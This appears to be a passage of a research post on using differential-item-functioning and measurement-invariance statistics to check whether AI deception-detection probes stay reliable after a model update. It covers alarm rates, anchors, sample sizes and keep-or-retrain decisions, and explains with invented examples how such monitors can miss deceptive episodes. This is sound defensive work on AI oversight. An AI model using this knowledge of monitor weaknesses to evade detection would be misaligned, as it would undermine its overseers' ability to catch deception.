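| Medical questions | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Fiction | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| All traffic | 1.0% | 1.0% |

False alarms on coding sessions more than doubled, but the total stayed the same because the other three rates fell. *Differential Item Functioning*, an online tutorial, calls this cancellation. Differences in the same direction can instead add up in the total.

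An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if cases that are equal on the construct but come from different groups have different chances of a given response. On an exam, the item is a question, the response is a right or wrong answer, and the groups might be boys and girls. For a deception probe, we can treat a scenario type as the item, an alarm or a score as the response, and the old and new checkpoints as the groups. Nobody appears to have published a DIF analysis of a deception probe, so the probe examples below are invented.

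### Comparing like with like

A difference in alarm rates between checkpoints is not enough to show DIF. Suppose a detector flags 10% of mildly deceptive episodes and 60% of seriously deceptive ones, whichever checkpoint wrote them. If the share of serious cases in a scenario type rises from 20% in one checkpoint to 40% in another, the alarm rate rises from 20% to 30%. Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, call this kind of overall difference "impact" and distinguish it from DIF, which is a difference between comparable cases, such as equally deceptive episodes from two checkpoints.

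Exam researchers usually match students on their total score, since every student answers many questions. An episode belongs to one scenario type, so it has no total score. The team needs a separate measure of how deceptive each episode is, such as grades from people or from a language model that isn't given the probe's scores.

The probe's own score won't work as the matching variable, because two episodes with the same score fall on the same side of the threshold and so can't differ in whether they trigger an alarm. Other probes in the battery are not much better, because one change in the activations can shift all their scores.

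### The Mantel-Haenszel test

Holland and Thayer (1986), in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, applied a method from biostatistics to this problem. The team sorts the episodes of one scenario type into bands by their independent deception grades, then compares the two checkpoints within each band. Suppose it has 100 episodes from each checkpoint in each band:

| Deception band | Old: alarm | Old: no alarm | New: alarm | New: no alarm |
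|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 90 | 20 | 80 |
| High | 60 | 40 | 75 | 25 |

Within a band, let A and B be the old checkpoint's episodes with and without an alarm, C and D the same for the new checkpoint, and N the total. The common odds ratio is

α = Σ(A × D/N) / Σ(B × C/N)

where the sums run over the bands. The low band contributes 10 × 80/200 = 4 to the top and 90 × 20/200 = 9 to the bottom. The high band contributes 7.5 and 15. The ratio is 11.5/24, or about 0.48, so the old checkpoint's odds of an alarm are roughly half the new one's among equally deceptive episodes.

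Researchers usually convert this to the delta scale:

Δ = −2.35 ln α

Here Δ is about 1.7. Zero would mean no DIF, and a positive Δ means the new checkpoint sets off more alarms. The Mantel-Haenszel chi-squared statistic is 8.3 with one degree of freedom (p = 0.004), so chance is an unlikely explanation if the episodes are independent.

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), a US testing organization, sorts items into three categories by the size of Δ and its statistical uncertainty. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, give the full rules:

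| Category | Rule |
|---|---|
| A, negligible | Δ is below 1 in size, or not significantly different from 0 |
| B, intermediate | Everything between A and C |
| C, large | Δ is at least 1.5 in size and significantly greater than 1 |

The size of Δ alone would put the example's scenario type in category C. But the standard error of Δ is about 0.58, and 1.7 is only 1.25 standard errors above 1, so the full rules put it in category B. With the same alarm rates, the team would need about 175 episodes per checkpoint and band, instead of 100, for it to reach category C.

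*A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012) found that the rule for category C often misses DIF even in large samples. The example has this problem too, since a scenario with a true Δ of 1.7 would be rated C only about a third of the time with samples of this size.

The ETS cutoffs also allow more drift than a company could accept in a detector that rarely raises alarms. A Δ of 1 corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.53. If half of one group gets an exam question right, 39% of an equally able group does. The same odds ratio raises a 1% false-alarm rate to about 1.5%, which adds 5,000 false alarms per million honest episodes. Any smaller increase would count as negligible under the cutoffs. A team would do better to choose its own margin for honest episodes, as it would for an overall intercept shift.

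### Logistic regression and non-uniform DIF

DIF is uniform if it has the same direction at every level of the construct. It is non-uniform if, for example, the new checkpoint sets off more alarms for mild deception but fewer for serious deception. The Mantel-Haenszel test can miss non-uniform DIF entirely. If alarms for mild deception rose from 10 to 20 and alarms for serious deception fell from 90 to 80, the common odds ratio would be exactly 1.

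Logistic regression can detect both kinds. For the episodes of one scenario type, the model is

log odds of an alarm = β₀ + β₁θ + β₂G + β₃(θ × G)

where θ is the independently measured level of deception and G is 0 for the old checkpoint and 1 for the new. The team first tests whether β₃, the interaction, is zero. If it is, the DIF is uniform and β₂ measures its size. If it isn't, the effect of the checkpoint depends on how deceptive the episode is.

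In the main example, with θ set to 0 for the low band and 1 for the high band, β₃ is −0.12 with a standard error of 0.52, so there is no sign of non-uniform DIF. Without the interaction, β₂ is about 0.74, and multiplying it by 2.35 gives the same Δ of 1.7. In the example where the changes cancel, β₃ is −1.6, nearly three standard errors from zero.

The logistic model can also use continuous grades instead of bands. Bands lose information, and if they are wide, the new checkpoint's episodes could be more deceptive than the old one's within the same band, which would look like DIF.

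These models have several effect-size measures, which do not always agree. Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková (2026), in *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning*, compared the measures in 1,008 simulated settings, with 100 to 10,000 people per group. They kept the cutoffs of 1 and 1.5 for Δ and applied them to items with statistically significant DIF. For uniform DIF, these cutoffs put 59% of the items in the right category.

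Another common measure is how much R², roughly the share of variation that the model explains, rises when the group term is added. With the usual cutoffs of 0.035 and 0.07, this measure correctly classified only 27% of items with uniform DIF, mostly because it underestimated large DIF. New cutoffs of 0.010 and 0.021 raised that share to 63%. Even with new cutoffs, the measure correctly classified only 42% of items with non-uniform DIF, and the logistic test failed to detect 47% of them. Cichrová and colleagues advise against using the measure for non-uniform DIF with fewer than 500 cases. Few teams will have that many labeled deceptive episodes for one scenario type.

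The choice of cutoff can also change how an item is classified in large samples. In a survey of 180,553 adolescents, about 83% of 15-year-olds reported sleeping difficulties, compared with 70% of 11-year-olds who had the same average score for health complaints. Δ was 1.66, which is large by the size cutoff. The gain in R² was 0.015, negligible by the old cutoffs and moderate by the new ones.

### Scores instead of alarms

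Reviewers have to deal with alarms, but comparing alarm rates is an inefficient way to find DIF among honest episodes. A team would need about 2,300 honest episodes of a given scenario type from each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false alarms from 1% to 2%. If honest scores follow a bell curve and only their mean has moved, a shift of 0.27 standard deviations would cause the same rise. Comparing mean scores would detect this shift with about 210 episodes per checkpoint.

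For scores, the team can fit the regression from the metric invariance test to one scenario type at a time. The group term then gives the change in that type's intercept, and the interaction gives the change in its loading.

Maeda and Lu use a version with bands for exam questions that have several score levels. They calculate the difference between the groups' mean scores in each band and average these differences, weighting each band by the share of the focal group (here, the new checkpoint's episodes) that falls in it. They then divide the average by the pooled standard deviation. Statistically significant values count as intermediate from 0.17 and as large from 0.25.

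Suppose a probe's mean score has risen by 0.4 in the low band and 0.2 in the high band, and three-quarters of each checkpoint's episodes are in the low band. The weighted difference is 0.35. If the pooled standard deviation is 1.9, the effect size is 0.18, which is barely intermediate. But real differences in deception increase the pooled standard deviation, which makes the effect size smaller. For monitoring, the spread of honest scores is a more useful unit. The test of the intercepts used that unit, and a shift of 0.4 about doubled a false-alarm rate of 1%.

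### How poor matching creates apparent DIF

Matching fails if the deception grades contain errors and the new checkpoint is more deceptive. Suppose that in some scenario type, 10% of the old checkpoint's episodes and 40% of the new one's are deceptive, and a judge labels 90% of all episodes correctly. Suppose also that the detector works identically on both checkpoints, flagging 1% of honest episodes and 75% of deceptive ones.

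Of the episodes the judge labels honest, 1.2% are actually deceptive for the old checkpoint and 6.9% for the new one. The detector therefore flags 1.9% of the old checkpoint's "honest" episodes and 6.1% of the new one's. In a DIF test, the false alarm rate would appear to have tripled, even though the detector has not changed.

Errors that depend on the scenario are worse. *Rating the Raters* (2026) tests whether language models judge hateful comments consistently. Of 90 combinations of nine models and ten questions about the comments, 30 showed significant interactions, meaning the model was unusually strict or lenient on that question. Reversing the order of the questions also significantly changed how strict four of the models were. If a judge of deception became more lenient about flattery when the new checkpoint phrased it more subtly, the probe would appear to have DIF for flattery.

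The matching variable can also fail because it combines several properties. The clearest example comes from an audit of refusals rather than deception. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) analyzed scores from HELM Safety, Stanford University's public leaderboard, to find out whether its datasets measure one attribute, a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Three of the four relevant datasets were too easy, with average pass rates of 92–94%. The fourth, HarmBench, is a set of prompts that try to elicit harmful behavior. Its average pass rate was 67%, so it still separated the 81 models.

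The audit used 398 HarmBench prompts: 199 direct harmful requests, 99 requests embedded in a longer context, and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Two language models graded each response, and a response passed only if both gave it a perfect score.

Stewart and colleagues first tested whether a single refusal ability could explain which AI models passed which prompts. They fitted item response models, which estimate an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each prompt. On held-out responses, the best item response model with one ability had a prediction error (log-loss) of 0.322, compared with 0.258 for one with a separate ability for each type of prompt. Abilities for direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.785, but the copyright ability correlated with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. Reproducing a protected text depends largely on whether the AI model has memorized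 it, which has little to do with refusing dangerous requests.

They then ran a DIF analysis comparing 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models, which had similar average pass rates (87% and 89%, respectively). For the Mantel-Haenszel test, they sorted the models into three bands by estimated refusal ability. They also ran a logistic regression that treated this ability as a continuous variable. The table shows how many prompts each method flagged when they estimated ability from different sets of prompts.

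| Matching variable | Mantel-Haenszel flags | Logistic flags |
|---|---|---|
| One overall refusal ability | 13 | 17 |
| Separate abilities for the three prompt types | 1 | 2 |
| Separate abilities for seven harm domains | 2 | 5 |

When models were matched on overall ability, 13 prompts seemed to favor one developer. Matching within prompt types left only one such prompt, a contextual request. With seven harm domains, both remaining Mantel-Haenszel flags and four of the five logistic flags were for cybercrime prompts.

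Matching models on an overall score could produce such flags. Suppose two models have the same total, but one is better at refusing copyright requests and the other at refusing direct ones. Matching treats them as equal, so each does unexpectedly well on individual prompts of the type it refuses better, even if every prompt measures its own type of refusal perfectly.

The same audit shows that a large gap between groups need not produce DIF. Closed models passed 78% of the prompts on average and open-weight models passed 51%, but the audit flagged no prompts in this comparison under any of the matching variables.

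Stewart and colleagues do not conclude that the developers' models behave alike once matched properly. They estimate each narrower ability from the same prompts that the test then examines, so the estimate can absorb a real difference between developers in that area. Under their looser, prompt-by-prompt cutoffs, the number of Mantel-Haenszel flags fell from 94 to 50, still above the 20 or so that chance alone would produce. Some of the excess may arise because models from the same developer are similar and so are not independent cases. The developer groups were also small.

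A team testing a deception probe could make both mistakes. If it matched episodes on a single grade for overall deception, it would pair mild concealment with mild flattery. Suppose the new checkpoint flatters more and conceals less, and the probe has always responded more strongly to concealment. Some scenario types would then show DIF even though the probe hadn't changed. Grading each type of deception separately would prevent this. But if the team instead matched sycophancy episodes on the probe's average score for sycophancy, the results would not show a shift that affected all of them.

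A real DIF effect isn't always a fault in the instrument. Maeda and Lu trained language models to predict DIF from the wording of about 42,000 English and mathematics questions for US schools. Many of the words associated with DIF came from minor topics that the exams were supposed to cover, not from irrelevant content. A scenario type flagged for the probe might likewise involve a kind of deception that gets the same grades as other kinds but different probe scores. Reading the episodes may help show whether the probe is instead responding to irrelevant wording, although Maeda and Lu note that reviewers often struggle to find the source of DIF.

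### Separating a general shift from DIF in particular scenarios

If an update raises every score by 0.4, a DIF test with independent grades will flag every scenario type, given enough data. To find the types that changed more or less than the rest, the team has to subtract the general shift. It estimates that shift from anchors, which are scenario types it assumes changed only by the general shift.

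Using all scenario types as anchors is simple, but it can make unchanged types look as if they have shifted. If three of ten types rise by 0.6 and the other seven stay the same, the average shift is 0.18. Relative to that average, the three types appear to rise by only 0.42 and the other seven appear to fall by 0.18. *A New Stopping Criterion for Rasch Trees* describes the same problem in exams, where a total score is a good matching variable only if no items have DIF or the effects cancel out.

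The usual remedy, purification, is to remove the types with the strongest DIF from the anchors, recalculate the general shift, test every type again, and repeat until the set of flagged types stops changing. In the example, removing the three shifted types brings the estimated general shift to zero, and the analysis correctly shows that those three rose by 0.6 and the others did not move.

Now suppose that six of the ten types have shifted by 0.6. The average shift is 0.36, so the four unchanged types are furthest from it. Purification removes those four first, treats 0.6 as the general shift, and reports that they have fallen by 0.6. *DIF Statistical Inference Without Knowing Anchoring Items* notes that these methods implicitly assume a fairly large set of items without DIF. That assumption is as risky for scenario types after an update as it is for probes. Absolute shifts on independently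 labeled honest episodes would show that six types had moved.

Zwick found that purification improves detection when most DIF runs in one direction but can reduce detection when DIF is balanced, and recommends purification if the likely pattern is unknown. *Differential item functioning (DIF) analyses of health-related quality of life instruments* warns that purification may suit short questionnaires less well, because removing items makes the matching score less precise. A test with ten scenario types has the same limitation.

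Starting with a few anchors may be better than removing suspicious items one by one. In the simulations in *Using restricted factor analysis to select anchor items*, choosing the 20% of items with the least sign of DIF gave the cleanest anchors in most conditions. On average, 0.68% of these anchors actually had DIF. The iterative procedure gave the most contaminated anchors in most conditions. But with ten scenario types, 20% is only two, so the estimate of the general shift would be less certain.

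*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) uses a small anchor set to study DIF in translated benchmarks. The groups are languages, and the measured property is the ability to answer correctly. About 100 language models of up to 20 billion parameters answered the same questions in several languages. The benchmarks were MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages, and Global MMLU, a translated version of MMLU, from which the study used 400 questions in seven languages.

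Models do worse in some languages overall, so Dhar and colleagues had to separate this from changes in the difficulty of particular questions. For each language, they chose as anchors the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking varied least across languages, and used these to put that language's difficulties on the same scale as the English ones. They then tested whether each remaining question had become harder or easier relative to the anchors.

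| | MGSM | Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with significant DIF, average | 48.3% | 31.8% |
| Range across languages | 34–63% | 21–69% |
| Average size of the difficulty shift, in log odds | 1.14 | 1.50 |

Across both benchmarks, a question's shift changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points on average, and by 38 points for flagged questions. Swahili had the highest share of flagged questions on Global MMLU and tied with Telugu for the highest on MGSM.

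The exact percentages depend on the method. Because the anchors were chosen for their stability in the same data, the test would miss a drift common to all of them. The DIF test also assumed that every question separates strong models from weak ones equally well. A question that separates them less well than the others will look easier in a language where all the models are weak. Some of the flags could come from this, since how well the questions separated models varied considerably between languages.

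Translation seems likely to affect individual questions as well as overall difficulty, so a single correction per language would probably not be enough for a multilingual deception detector. The team could treat each combination of scenario type and language as an item, but it would then have fewer episodes per item.

### Testing many scenario types

If a team tests 40 scenario types at the 5% level and nothing has changed, it should expect two false flags. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, from the testing company ACT, notes that when only about 5% of items are flagged, many of the flags could be errors. Using a stricter threshold reduces these errors but also misses more real DIF.

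The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 40 scenario types would need a p-value below 0.00125 to be flagged. The worked example, with p = 0.004, would no longer be significant. The Benjamini-Hochberg method, which Dhar and colleagues used, is less strict. It is designed to keep the expected share of false flags among all flags below a chosen level, such as 5%. If three other scenario types had smaller p-values, this method would flag the worked example too.

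Stewart and colleagues instead simulated 5,000 sets of responses with no DIF, ran the whole analysis on each, and recorded the largest statistic for any prompt. They flagged a real prompt only if its statistic exceeded 95% of these maximums. If the simulated data are realistic, this limits the chance of any false flags to 5% within each family of tests. With three families, one for each prompt type, the chance of at least one false flag is about 14%, so the single flag that remained after matching within types could easily be an accident.

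### Paired prompts and shared templates

The standard Mantel-Haenszel and logistic tests assume independent episodes, so they don't suit prompts run on both checkpoints. A paired test is more sensitive for alarms, as it is for mean scores.

Suppose both checkpoints answer the same 1,000 coding prompts honestly. The detector flags 10 responses from the old checkpoint and 22 from the new one, including both responses to 9 of the prompts. A test that treats the two sets of responses as independent gives a p-value of about 0.03. McNemar's test uses only the prompts where the two results differ. The detector flags only the old checkpoint's response on 1 prompt and only the new checkpoint's on 13. If the checkpoint made no difference, these prompts would split about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would have a probability of about 0.002. Only the paired result would survive a Bonferroni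 correction for 20 scenario types.

*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) applies McNemar-type tests to models that answered the same questionnaire items in Chinese and English, to find items that they could answer in one language but not the other. The paper does not call this conventional DIF, because the tests don't adjust for an underlying trait. Comparing probe scores across checkpoints has the same problem if one checkpoint lied in response to a prompt and the other was honest. The team can restrict the test to pairs with the same deception label, or control for deception in a regression that allows for correlation between responses to the same prompt.

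Shared templates cause the opposite problem by making the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose the 100 episodes in each cell of the worked example came from ten templates with ten variations each, with different templates for each checkpoint. If alarms from the same template correlate at 0.3, each cell is only as informative as about 27 independent episodes. The standard error of Δ rises from 0.58 to 1.1, so a Δ of 1.7 is no longer statistically significant.

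A permutation test can account for pairing, templates and multiple testing at once. The team takes matched pairs with the same deception label and randomly swaps the old and new results within them, swapping all pairs from one template together. It then recalculates the DIF statistic for every scenario type, records the largest, and repeats the process several thousand times. A scenario type is flagged if its real statistic exceeds 95% of the recorded maximums. If the scores have also shifted overall, the team should subtract that shift from the new checkpoint's scores before running the test. Otherwise the test will also flag scenario types that only moved with the overall shift.

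## Deciding whether to keep, recalibrate or retrain a detector

After an update, a team might find that one probe's intercept has moved and that honest coding sessions set off more alarms than before, but have too few deceptive episodes to measure that probe's loading precisely. It must still decide whether to keep the detector, reset its threshold or train a new probe. Lai and Zhang (2021) point out that differences in loadings and DIF statistics don't directly show whether a test has become worse at selecting people. The same is true of a detector, so the decision should depend on how many deceptive episodes the detector will miss and how many honest ones it will flag.

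### A procedure for one update

Most of the preparation has to happen before the old checkpoint goes out of service. The team should save:

- the old checkpoint itself, with its chat template and serving settings, because several tests run both models on the same text
- the probe's weights, offset, layer, token positions and any scaling constants, along with the threshold and the data behind it
- the labeled transcripts, their prompts and templates, and the instructions that the graders followed
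- the activations for those transcripts, so that the team can later try new probes on the old checkpoint without running it

The activations need little space. For Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, one average activation from each of the 80 layers takes up about 1.3 megabytes per episode in a 16-bit format, so 10,000 episodes fit in 13 gigabytes.

Before looking at any scores from the new checkpoint, the team writes down its margins, meaning the largest increases in missed deceptions and false alarms that it would accept. It then works through five steps:

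1. Run the old checkpoint twice to measure the noise, then replay the saved transcripts through both checkpoints and score them with the frozen probe.
2. Let the new checkpoint respond to honest prompts and current traffic. Compare the mean score, the spread and the number of alarms with the old checkpoint's, overall and by scenario type.
3. Collect deceptive episodes from the new checkpoint and have graders label them without seeing the probe's scores. Estimate the detection rate and the loading.
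4. Fit a new probe on the new checkpoint and compare it with the frozen one on the same held-out episodes.
5. Convert the results into missed deceptions and false alarms, and compare these with the margins.

All of this assumes that the detector's score played no part in training the model.

| Results on the new checkpoint | Likely explanation | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms and missed deceptions are both within the margins | Any change is too small to matter | Keep the detector |
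| Honest scores have moved, but d′ has held up | The offset or scale of the scores has changed | Reset the threshold, then measure detection again |
| A few scenario types set off many more false alarms | DIF | Set separate thresholds for those types, or add them to the probe's training data |
| Detection has fallen overall, but not among equally deceptive episodes | The new checkpoint's deception is milder | Keep the probe and consider a lower threshold |
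| The frozen probe's d′ has fallen, but a refitted probe does well | The old direction no longer fits | Retrain |
| Frozen and refitted probes both do badly | There is no linear signal, or the labels are wrong | Check the labels and rely on another monitor |
| The confidence intervals extend beyond the margins | There is too little data | Collect more episodes and treat the detector as unverified |

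The last row will probably apply most often at first, because the team will have few labeled deceptive episodes. The team can leave the detector running in the meantime, but shouldn't rely on it.

### Why a non-significant difference isn't enough

Suppose a detector flags 3 of 300 honest episodes from the old checkpoint and 7 of 300 from the new one. The difference is not statistically significant (p is about 0.2), but that doesn't show that the false-alarm rate is unchanged. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 0.7 percentage points to a rise of 3.4, so the true rate may have quadrupled.

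A significance test rejects the hypothesis that nothing has changed only if the evidence against it is strong, and a small dataset rarely provides strong evidence. A team could therefore "pass" every invariance test simply by collecting very few episodes.

A small measured loss in a probe's performance does not rule out a larger one. Tsatsos measured only small changes in AUROC when transferring harmful-request probes to four distilled models, but the 95% intervals allowed losses of up to 0.045, 0.034, 0.014 and 0.006. These intervals were somewhat too narrow because the test folds shared most of their training prompts. He describes the result as "similar observed accuracy, not demonstrated equivalence". Taking the intervals at face value, a team willing to lose 0.02 AUROC would have had adequate evidence that the loss was within that limit for two of the four models.

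In an equivalence test, the team instead assumes that the change is larger than the margin and looks for evidence that it is smaller. For a quantity that could move in either direction, such as an intercept, the team runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a rise beyond the margin and one to rule out a fall beyond it. If each test uses the 5% level, both pass exactly when the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin.

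The team can set the margins by deciding how many extra errors a day it would accept. For example, suppose a service handles a million episodes a day, of which 100 are deceptive. Its detector catches 90% of the deceptive episodes and flags 1% of the honest ones, so it misses 10 deceptions and raises about 10,000 false alarms. If the team would accept 10 more misses and 5,000 more false alarms a day, the new detection rate must be at least 80% and the new false-alarm rate at most 1.5%. A one-sided test is enough to check each limit.

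The detector has to pass both tests, so the team doesn't need to correct for multiple testing. Requiring both reduces the chance of approving a bad detector by luck, but increases the chance of rejecting a good one.

### How many episodes the tests need

If a detector raises no alarms on 300 independent benign episodes, the team can be 95% confident that the detector's false-alarm rate is below about 1%. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no alarms would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. In general, zero alarms in n episodes gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, so bounding the rate at 0.1% takes about 3,000 episodes with no alarms.

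This shortcut works only if the true rate is well below the bound. A detector with a true rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance of raising no alarms in 300 episodes. One with a true rate of 1% will raise three alarms on average, which would give an upper bound of about 2.6%. Showing that such a detector is still within the 1.5% margin takes far more data.

The next table gives approximate sample sizes for an 80% chance of passing a one-sided test at the 5% level.

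| What the team wants to show | True rate | Independent episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate below 1.5% | 1% | 3,200 honest |
| Detection rate above 80% | 90% | 85 deceptive |
| Detection rate above 85% | 90% | 280 deceptive |

A sample of 20 deceptive episodes is almost useless for this purpose, because even if the detector catches 19 of them, the one-sided 95% lower bound on its detection rate is 78%, just outside the margin.

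These numbers are higher when episodes share templates. If the 300 benign episodes came from 30 templates, and alarms from the same template had a correlation of 0.3, zero alarms would put the upper bound on the false-alarm rate at about 3.7%.

If a detector has to pass separately on ten scenario types, an unchanged detector with an 80% chance of passing each will pass all ten only about 11% of the time. It makes more sense to set separate margins only for the two or three types where errors would do the most harm, and to use DIF flags to decide which of the others need a closer look.

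### Judging partial invariance by its errors

Millsap and Kwok (2004) proposed judging a partially invariant test by its effect on selection. *Understanding the Impact of Partial Factorial Invariance on Selection Accuracy* (Lai, Kwok and colleagues, 2017) explains the method and provides software for it.

The method uses one cutoff on the construct, which defines whom the test should select, and another on the total observed score, which determines whom it does select. From the estimated loadings, intercepts, error variances and distribution of the construct, the researcher calculates how many people in each group are correctly selected, wrongly selected, correctly rejected and wrongly rejected. The researcher then repeats the calculation with the differing parameters made equal across groups. The change in the error rates is the practical effect of the violation.

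The effect on selection can be small even when several items work differently across groups. In one of Lai and colleagues' invented examples, three of four items had different intercepts in the two groups, but the differences nearly canceled out. Sensitivity, the share of suitable people whom the test selects, fell only from 63.8% to 62.7% in the affected group. In another example, two of the loadings were also lower in that group, and its sensitivity fell to 52.9%.

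They also applied the method to published results from a depression questionnaire given to older people in China and the Netherlands. On the subscale for lack of positive feelings, the estimates differed between the countries for only one of the four items. With a common cutoff, the subscale would identify 45.6% of the Dutch people most lacking in positive feelings, compared with 60.9% if that item had been invariant.

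Few researchers carry out this analysis. Lai and colleagues examined 79 articles that cited Millsap and Kwok and tested real data for invariance, and found only one that had carried it out.

For a detector, the groups are the two checkpoints and the cutoff on the observed score is the alarm threshold. The team also has to decide how deceptive an episode must be to warrant an alarm. It should then calculate the error rates twice, once with the old measurement parameters and once with the new, using the new checkpoint's distribution of deception both times. Any difference in errors then comes from the measurement, not from a change in how much the model deceives.

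This example uses a detector that averages four probes. Each probe has a loading of 3.6 and independent errors with a standard deviation of 2, so the average's error has a standard deviation of 1. Deception is either present or absent, and the scores follow bell curves. Honest scores average zero, and the threshold is 2.33. The table shows the detector's results over a million episodes, 100 of them deceptive, when probes A and B change and the other two don't.

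| Change in probes A and B | False alarms | Missed deceptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 10 |
| A's intercept rises by 1, B's falls by 1 | 10,000 | 10 |
| Both intercepts rise by 1 | 34,000 | 4 |
| Both intercepts fall by 1 | 2,400 | 22 |
| Both loadings halve | 10,000 | 35 |

With enough data, a test of equal intercepts would reject equality in the second, third and fourth rows. The team can still keep the detector as it is in the second row, and can reset the threshold in the third and fourth. In the last row, a new threshold won't help much, because catching 90% of the deceptive episodes again would cause about 78,000 false alarms.

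A weakened probe can still be worth keeping. If A and B were dropped after their loadings halved, the remaining two probes would miss about 41 deceptions instead of 35 at the same false-alarm rate, because an average of two probes is noisier than an average of four.

The results are only as accurate as the estimated parameters, and real scores have uneven tails, so a team should repeat the calculation on resampled episodes to get an interval for each error count. With several hundred labeled deceptive episodes, it can skip the statistical model and count the errors directly.

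### What an alarm means when deception becomes rarer

Even a perfectly invariant detector can produce alarms that mean something different after an update. With a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right depends heavily on how common deception is:

| Share of episodes that are deceptive | Correct alarms per million episodes | False alarms per million episodes | Alarms that are right |
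|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

If post-training cuts deception from 1% of episodes to 0.1%, the share of alarms that reviewers find to be false will rise from 52% to 92%. The rise comes from the model's improvement, but reviewers might conclude that the probe has broken.

This is an instance of a general conflict between measurement invariance and predictive invariance. Predictive invariance means that episodes with the same score are equally likely to be deceptive on both checkpoints. Millsap showed for the common factor model that, except in some unusual cases, a test can't have both properties when the groups differ on the construct. Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008), in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, note that psychologists had long treated the two as nearly the same.

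A team could raise the threshold so that an alarm is as likely to be correct as it was before. In the example, moving the threshold from 2.33 to about 3.2 standard deviations above the honest mean would make 48% of alarms correct again at the lower rate of deception, but the detector would then catch only about two-thirds of deceptive episodes. An equally deceptive episode could set off an alarm on the old checkpoint but not on the new one.

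Borsboom and colleagues argue that psychologists should prefer measurement invariance in defining bias, because otherwise a test could count as unbiased while giving equally able people different expected scores. For monitoring, I expect the choice to depend on the purpose.

 A team that compares checkpoints needs measurement invariance, whereas one that plans reviewers' workloads also needs to know how often an alarm is right.

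When deception comes in degrees, the detection rate can change without any change in the probe. Borsboom and colleagues show that if two groups have the same spread on the construct but different averages, an invariant test has higher sensitivity in the group with the higher average. More of that group's qualifying cases lie far above the cutoff, where the test rarely misses them. Heesen and Romeijn (2022) later corrected and generalized these results in *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited*. In a fully invariant example from Lai and colleagues, with averages half a standard deviation apart, sensitivity was 67.7% in the higher group and 63.8% in the lower one. If a new checkpoint told milder lies, a detector's detection rate would fall in the same way, so the procedure compares detection among equally deceptive episodes.

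Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, works out how far apart two cases with the same score can be. Let κ be the difference between the groups' averages on the construct, and let ω be the test's reliability, the share of the variance in scores that comes from the construct. If scalar invariance holds and ω is the same in both groups, the expected difference on the construct between two people with the same score is

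κ(1 − ω)

When κ is half a standard deviation and reliability is 0.8, the difference is 0.1 standard deviations. Sočan concludes that the problem is often negligible for reliable tests.

A detector that is reliable on a balanced test set can be unreliable when deception is rare, because reliability depends on how much the construct varies. The four-probe detector has an ω of about 0.76 on a test set that is half deceptive. In traffic where 1% of episodes are deceptive, its ω falls to about 0.11, which means about 89% of the variance in its scores is noise.

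### Objections from psychometricians

Exact invariance is uncommon in psychology. *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science* reviewed 426 articles with open data and found 929 comparisons between groups or time points, of which only 4% had been tested for invariance. When the reviewers ran 174 tests themselves, scalar invariance held in 26% and invariance failed completely in 58%. Either many published comparisons are unsound, or the standard is stricter than most comparisons require.

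Some psychometricians take the second view, arguing that a difference between group averages is meaningful even if items behave differently across groups, just as a drug has an average effect even if it helps some patients more than others. If everyone answers the same fixed set of items, it doesn't matter that a different set would have given a different result. Removing the items that differ may make a test less valid, because the difference may be part of the construct being measured.

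Much of this argument applies to detectors. A detector that always averages the same four probes needs only that average to be stable, as the canceling intercepts showed, and dropping the changed probes made detection worse. But the argument is about group averages, while an alarm threshold applies to one episode at a time, so honest programmers can still set off more alarms even when the group average is stable.

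The same critics object that statistics alone can't determine how to handle a failed test, because every method relies on an assumption about which items changed. The three anchor probes discussed earlier had this problem, and their estimates of the rise in deception ranged from 0.27 to 0.80. The critics suggest treating such disagreement as another source of uncertainty, which seems right for probes too. A team should report the whole range unless it has a good reason to trust one anchor. The team has one advantage over survey researchers, since it can sometimes establish independently whether an episode was deceptive.

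Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) raise a different objection in *Non-invariance?*, arguing that much of the non-invariance in international surveys is an arithmetic effect of scales with fixed endpoints. When a country's average is close to one end of the scale, its answers have little room to vary, which changes how the items correlate even if people everywhere understand the questions in the same way. They also find that non-invariance does not harm a measure's relations with other variables.

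Squashing a probe's scores to between 0 and 1 can make a uniform shift look like a change in loading. Adding 1 to the raw score of a logistic probe moves an output of 0.50 to 0.73, but an output of 0.01 only to 0.03. The same shift would look large for doubtful episodes and tiny for clearly honest ones. Raw linear scores have no endpoints, so a team should test those instead.

Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues, in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2022), reply that several of Welzel and colleagues' key arguments are conceptually and statistically wrong. The two groups disagree, for example, about whether survey items reflect a value that people already hold or jointly define it, as prices define a cost-of-living index. Meuleman and colleagues say the second interpretation lacks sufficient theoretical support. The first is the natural one for deception probes,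 because an episode is deceptive or honest whatever the probes' scores are. A change in the scores can therefore be an error.

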